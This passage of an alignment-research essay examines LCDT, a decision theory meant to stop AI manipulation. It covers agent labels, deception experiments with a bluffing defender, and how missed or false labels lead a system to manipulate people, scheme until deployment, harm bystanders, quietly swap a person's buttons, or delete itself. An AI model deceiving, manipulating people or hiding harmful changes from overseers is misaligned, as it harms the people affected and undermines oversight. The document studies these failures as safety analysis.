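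Shimi and Hubinger give no evidence for their claim that people tend to see too many agents, and it may not hold for the candidates that matter most here. People readily attribute intentions to things with faces or voices, but they might overlook a trading program that runs on a server, or a committee that they know only through its forms. An adaptation test would treat these like any other candidate.

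Both suggestions also need protection from the system's own training. Each label takes away something the system could have used to do its task, so if the designers train the whole model to improve task performance, training will tend to favor versions with fewer labels. The designers should therefore train the labels only on how well they match the human judgments or test results.

A sensible combination would use imitation for the first labels and keep any label that either method supports. The short adaptation test could then help find agents that people missed, though it would miss some candidates too, including the LCDT system itself.

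### The system's own later decisions

LCDT treats the system's own later decisions as those of other agents and cuts the arrows into them. Neither Shimi and Hubinger nor Kenton and colleagues discuss whether these decisions would pass an adaptation test, but their definitions together imply a problem.

Suppose developers train an LCDT system, freeze its weights and deploy it. Like the frozen network that steered the triangle, it no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. Under a strict test of the frozen system alone, tomorrow's action therefore counts as an ordinary variable. LCDT doesn't cut arrows into ordinary variables, so the system can consider how today's decision affects tomorrow's action.

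For example, suppose no other agent is involved and the system loses 1 point if it writes itself a note today. If it finds the note tomorrow, it will follow the instructions and gain 5 points. Let r be the prior probability that it writes the note. If tomorrow's action has the label, LCDT cuts the arrow from the note to that action, so the system expects to gain 5r tomorrow whatever it does today. Writing the note then has an expected value of 5r − 1 and not writing it has 5r, so the system doesn't write it. Without the label, writing the note is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and not writing it is worth 0, so the system writes it.

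The system can then plan through its future selves by saving resources or leaving instructions for them. Some of LCDT's results still hold. In iterated imitation, the human's last choice is still labeled, so the system still sees no gain in failing on purpose. But Hubinger also argues that a system using LCDT will never decide to stop using it, because it believes that modifying itself would change nothing. That argument requires the system's later decisions to be labeled. Without those labels, the system can see that a different decision rule would lead to different actions, and whether it keeps LCDT depends on how the two rules compare.

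The tester could get the labels back in several ways. She could draw a wider boundary that includes the system's training, as Kenton and colleagues recommend in many cases. She could define the policy as what the system does after reading the conversation so far, and a system that learns from context might then pass. Or she could use a behavioral test, which would probably classify the system's later actions as goal-directed whenever no people are involved.

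The simplest solution is for the designers, who know which outputs belong to the system, to mark all of them as decisions without testing them. This works well for a single program on a single machine. It is less clear whether it works for copies on other machines, or for a new model that the system helps to train. Other companies' frozen AI systems would fail the strict test for the same reason, and in that case the designers may not know which variables to mark.

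They also have to decide how finely to divide the system's own activity. A commenter on the LCDT post pointed out that capable reasoning usually takes many steps. If each step counts as a separate decision, and the system's prior is that it will do nothing later, it has no reason to think a problem through or gather information first. If its prior is that it will keep reasoning much as it does now, long-term planning returns. Shimi replied that LCDT can still think things through when it simulates another system, but agreed that this is an issue if people want it to solve problems directly.

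The calculation also grows. Another commenter noted that if the system makes ten later decisions, averaging over the prior for each generally means adding ten more diagrams to the graph, one for the observations that feed into each decision.

### Does a simulated agent count as an agent?

LCDT's main use is to imitate people, and a system needs to simulate a person to imitate them well. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Joe Collman argues that any test broad enough to label the person an agent will label the simulation one too. If a person A and a simulation S satisfy S(x) = A(x) for every input x in some range, and A's behavior over that range makes A an agent, then S's behavior makes S an agent as well. Collman doesn't think it would help much if the two were only approximately equal.

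If the simulation is labelled an agent, LCDT interferes with the simulation. Suppose the system considers an adjustment that would make the simulation more accurate. The adjustment affects the final answer partly through components that count as agents and partly through others. LCDT ignores the influence that passes through agents, so it will usually misjudge the adjustment's effect.

Hubinger accepts this as a real concern, but only if the system actually runs an agent inside itself. The goal of imitating an agent causes no difficulty, Hubinger argues, because the person being imitated is outside the system and no causal arrow leads to her. Hubinger expects LCDT to simulate agents entirely by non-agentic means, and thinks this might be safer than running real ones. However, it may be impossible to do this efficiently, Hubinger adds, and the system would have to know which of its own internal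 computations to label as agents.

Collman answered that the system could represent a simulation as many small parts, none of which is an agent. But it could represent a living person in the same way, and then nothing would stop it from manipulating her.

The strength of Collman's argument depends on the test. It is conclusive for a behavioral test, because such a test has to give the same verdict to two systems with the same inputs and outputs. For an adaptation test, it depends on the range of inputs. If they include being told that an action now has different consequences, an exact simulation of a person will adapt as the person does and pass. If the simulation only has to answer a few arithmetic questions, it might fail even though the person would pass. Collman considered this possibility, noting that a system that reproduces only a restricted version of an agent's behavior may not share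 its agency.

Only an internal test could distinguish a full simulation of a person from the person. Hubinger's phrase "non-agentic means" makes sense only if agency depends on how a system produces its behavior. But Shimi and Hubinger also want a person to count as an agent even when the model describes her as a mechanism, which is easiest if agency depends on what she does. LCDT therefore seems to need a behavioral definition of agency for people and a structural one for simulations of people.

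The designers could use both definitions, one for everything outside the system's hardware and the other for everything inside, but this has its own risk. In one problem from the LCDT post, a system can alter its own model of the human it imitates. A system using ordinary CDT makes the simulated human always choose the same action, because that makes her easier to predict. An LCDT system may have the same incentive if the designers exempt the simulation from the labels.

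### Actions that create agents

In a comment, Shimi explains that LCDT assumes a finished causal graph. The system consults its world model, draws the graph, labels which variables are decisions, makes the cuts, and only then compares its actions. But some actions determine whether an agent will exist. For example, a system could start a training run that produces a capable assistant, or it could write a simple script. The graph needs a variable for what the resulting program does. Whether that variable is a decision depends on which action the system takes, but the system has to label it before choosing an action.

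The cautious solution is to label the variable if any available action would make it a decision. Suppose the assistant would produce results worth 10 and has a prior probability of 0.1, the script would produce results worth 6 and has a prior probability of 0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0 and has a prior probability of 0.7. With the label, the system calculates the same expected value for every action, 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2, so it has no reason to write even the harmless script.

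Alternatively, the designers could let the label depend on the action. The system would then apply the cut when it evaluates the assistant, but not when it evaluates the script. The assistant would still be worth 2.2, and the script would be worth its full 6. The system would write the script, which is probably what the designers want. But it would have a reason to prefer programs that narrowly fail the test for agency, because it can include their results in its evaluation. It would build the most capable program that the test doesn't classify as an agent.

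Neither solution stops the system from creating an agent by accident, which Collman distinguishes from aiming to create one. An LCDT system might improve a useful program many times, and one of those improvements might turn it into an agent. The system would then ignore even great harm done by that agent, because it believes it can't influence the agent's decisions. Collman suspects that no rule can make a system completely indifferent to its influence on something and also reliably keep the system from creating that thing.

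Collman suggested two changes, without much confidence in either. One is to let an LCDT system keep its links to certain other LCDT systems, in a fixed order, so that it could safely create them, though this wouldn't prevent accidents. The other is to add a variable immediately after the system's decision that represents what other agents will be able to do, and to treat that variable as part of those agents. This makes the graph more consistent, but the system then predicts that many of its actions will have almost no effect.

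Hubinger doesn't require LCDT to avoid harm by itself. If a system tends to create agents carelessly, it will probably do so in training too, where the developers can correct it. They can do this only if training gives the system similar opportunities and they recognize the result as an agent.

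## What wrong labels cost

If designers fail to label an agent as one, a system using LCDT will plan to influence that agent's decisions, as it would under CDT. If they label something that isn't an agent, the system will ignore effects it should take into account.

### Missed agents

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a small game that shows how much one label can matter. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender holds its ground or retreats. An attacker sees this move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if the attacker leaves it alone, and 1 point for holding when strong or retreating when weak.

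Most defenders are strong, so the attacker does best to attack only those that retreat. Against this attacker, a weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for bluffing, and a program trained without safeguards learned to bluff. The researchers trained another program with the arrow from its move to the attacker's decision removed, much as LCDT would do. Its move then appeared not to affect the risk of attack, so it learned to retreat when weak. Honesty earns an average of 2.8 points per game and bluffing earns 2.9, so an LCDT system would bluff if its designers forgot to label the attacker as an agent.

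In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Koen Holtman expects imperfect labels to suppress some kinds of manipulation, and he is less pessimistic about them than Shimi and Hubinger. The definition of LCDT supports him. If the designers label nine out of ten people as agents, the system can plan to manipulate the tenth, but it can't plan to influence the other nine through her, because LCDT still cuts the arrows into their decisions.

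The overseer's reaction is probably the worst one to leave unlabeled, because the system then has the same reason as an ordinary schemer to behave well until deployment.

A missed label does more harm when the system is better at influencing people. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, presents studies by the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. AI systems were better than humans at deception, and frontier models showed gains of 12 to 16 percentage points in persuasion. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) argues that deception requires both an incentive and abilities such as planning. LCDT removes the incentive but not the abilities, so a missed label restores the incentive to a system that may already be very persuasive.

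### False alarms

Holtman considers an LCDT system that acts to earn rewards. If a person gives the rewards, the system is indifferent between all policies, as in the approval problem. If a sensor and some software compute them, the system may perform very well, and it loses much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders. Mislabeling the software as an agent would therefore make a useful system ignore its rewards.

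A single false label breaks a path. Suppose a system's action reaches its goal through a chain of ten ordinary variables, and the test wrongly labels each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chain stays intact with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the false alarm rate is 0.3, this falls to about 0.03. The test would break paths most often in systems that work through long chains of machinery.

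False alarms can also be dangerous. If a warehouse robot's model labels the sprinklers as an agent, the robot plans as if its own actions don't affect whether they come on, so it doesn't account for the water damage it would cause by running a hot machine underneath them.

Even correct labels have a drawback, since they leave an agent using LCDT unable to ask someone to open a door. Sahbane and colleagues found the same problem in another game. One player knows a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report, and the other sees it and bets on the number. The first player can score only by influencing the bet, so with the arrow to the bet removed, the program had nothing to learn from. If it reports at random and the other player believes it, the bet is right a third of the time, compared with every time if the reports are honest.

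Sahbane and colleagues avoided this loss with shielding, a method that checks each new policy and rejects deceptive ones. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. However, it needs an exact definition of deception, which Shimi and Hubinger wanted to avoid, and the check went through every possible state of the game.

### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a variable is an agent's decision, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Labeling the variable has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it unlabeled has an expected cost of pM. Labeling is therefore cheaper when

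p > F / (F + M)

Elkan (2001) derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

If a miss has a loss of 99 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, designers should label a system an agent when the probability that it is one exceeds 0.01. In the gridworld experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle that moved at random had a 0.08 probability of being an agent. Labeling it has an expected loss of 0.92, compared with 7.92 for leaving it unlabeled, so the designers should label it. The odds against the circling triangle being an agent were 290 million to 1, so the designers should leave it unlabeled unless a miss is more than 290 million times as bad as a false alarm.

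With such a low threshold, the designers label almost every system for which the test is inconclusive. The clockwork toy that always rolls right gets a label if they only watch it, because its behavior leaves the probability that it is an agent at one half. With the detection rates used earlier, it would take six independent negative results from an internal test to bring that probability below 0.01.

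The random walker's label also depends on giving "agent" and "device" equal priors, and most variables in a large world model are probably not decisions. If only 1% are, the random walker's probability of being an agent falls from 0.08 to about 0.0009, and the designers should leave it unlabeled. The probability exceeds the threshold only if decisions make up more than about 11% of the variables.

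*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a threshold based on costs also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 8% of the variables given a probability of 0.08 should turn out to be decisions. Nobody has shown that the gridworld figures, which depend on a list of four balloons, are calibrated. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding its threshold by experiment. The designers could do the same by running their test on variables they already understand and choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this procedure and adds that each case can have its own threshold if the costs differ. That seems sensible here because missing the overseer is much worse than missing a housefly.

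Applying the formula to one variable at a time fails when a model splits a person into many parts. Suppose the model represents her as 100 variables, and the test gives each a 0.005 probability of being a decision. The designers would label none of them as a decision, although together they make up a person. The designers would also have to test groups of variables, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of variables.

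### What correct labels do not cure

Every label is correct in Collman's burnt kite example. Suppose the owner is equally likely to fly her kite left, fly it right or wave her arms, but if the system burns the kite, she can only wave her arms. If the system's prior probability of burning the kite is 0.1, it assigns probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 to her flying the kite, whether or not it burns the kite. The system scores 1 point if she flies the kite and 0.01 for the warmth of the fire. It calculates a value of 0.61 for burning the kite and 0.60 for leaving it alone, so it burns the kite. The true values are 0.01 for burning it and 0.67 for leaving it alone.

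Collman argues that almost any action changes what other people can do next. An LCDT system must therefore either believe that its actions do nothing or plan with a model that contradicts itself. Hubinger accepts the contradiction, since it doesn't affect what the system learns. Holtman adds that the calculation will still score every action. It might, for example, predict that the owner goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. But Holtman admits that scores from such a model may be garbage.

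In another of Collman's examples, a person is about to press button A or B, and the system can swap the wires so that each button does what the other did. If she presses A nine times out of ten and the system's goal is B's original result, swapping the wires raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. LCDT cuts the arrow into her choice, but this doesn't remove the incentive to swap, because the swap changes only what her choice does.

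Shimi at first classed this as open misbehavior rather than deception, since the system has no reason to hide the swap from someone whose choice it thinks it can't affect. Collman agreed that the system wouldn't try to hide the swap, but pointed out that it has no reason to reveal it either. If developers keep correcting the swaps they notice, only the unnoticed ones will remain.

LCDT also protects people's decisions but not their bodies. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent that can reach an ice cream by a long path, for a reward of 1, or a short path, for a reward of 10. A bystander blocks the short path, but the agent can push her into the river. The paper's method lets designers mark her position as something the agent must not use as a means, and the agent then takes the long path. LCDT doesn't protect her position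 because it isn't a decision. If an LCDT agent's prior is that its next move will be the short path with probability q and the long path otherwise, it values pushing her at 10q + (1 − q). For any q above 0, this is more than the long path's reward of 1, so it pushes her.

Collman's last example is a system that deletes itself to free up disk space. Under LCDT, the system assumes that its later self will act the same way whatever it does now. If the space is worth 0.01 and tomorrow's work is worth 10, the system values deletion at 10.01 and carrying on at 10, so it deletes itself and the work never gets done. Failing to label the later self as an agent would help here, because the system would then treat tomorrow's action as an ordinary variable and predict that deletion prevents it. Collman notes that the result also depends on how the designers draw the graph. If deletion frees memory only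 by changing how much the later self uses, and the graph counts that usage as part of the later self, LCDT assigns no benefit to deletion.

### How far the replies reach

Hubinger again replies mainly that a system which would delete itself in deployment will also do so in training, where the developers can correct it. Collman accepts that LCDT removes the incentive to deceive, but doubts that developers could find a system that behaves well in training. For almost any goal, an LCDT system will accept terrible effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere.

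Hubinger answers that a system whose goal is to imitate an idealized human doesn't have this problem, because that human wouldn't delete the system to save disk space.

For a system with any other goal, developers can correct only the harms they recognize during training. Some harms, such as pushing a person into a river, are unacceptable even once. Correcting side effects one at a time has the same weakness that Shimi and Hubinger saw in forbidding deceptive acts one at a time.

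Farquhar and colleagues state that removing an incentive to influence something makes a system safe only if that thing is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. The kite and the buttons are not stable in this sense. In the paper's simulation of a recommendation system, removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

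### Signs of a wrong label

Shimi and Hubinger hope that an overseer could inspect both the decision rule and the labeled graph. She could then look for missed agents by varying the system's action in the altered graph and checking, for each person in the model, whether the prediction of what that person does changes. If it does, LCDT has failed to cut an arrow.

Without that access, the overseer could adapt the test for intention that Sahbane and colleagues use. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In the game with the attacker, a bluffing defender switches to the honest policy once the attacker is certain not to attack, which shows that it was bluffing to prevent an attack. The overseer could fix a person's reaction in the same way and see whether the system changes its plan.

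| What the overseer sees | Likely mistake | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system spends resources to tell someone something | Missed agent | It is imitating a person who would do so |
| It behaves better when it thinks someone is watching | Missed overseer | Its goal rewards good behavior only when a sensor is on |
| Its plan changes when she fixes a suspected variable | Missed agent | The variable is an ordinary tool |
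| It is indifferent between actions with very different results | False alarm | A real person is on the path |
| It predicts a machine correctly but never uses it | False alarm | Using the machine isn't worth the cost |

To check a suspected false alarm, a researcher could remove the label in a simulation and see whether the system does better. An improvement doesn't prove the label was wrong, because the system would also do better if she removed the label from a person who could open a door for it. She still has to find out whether the variable is a person or a machine.
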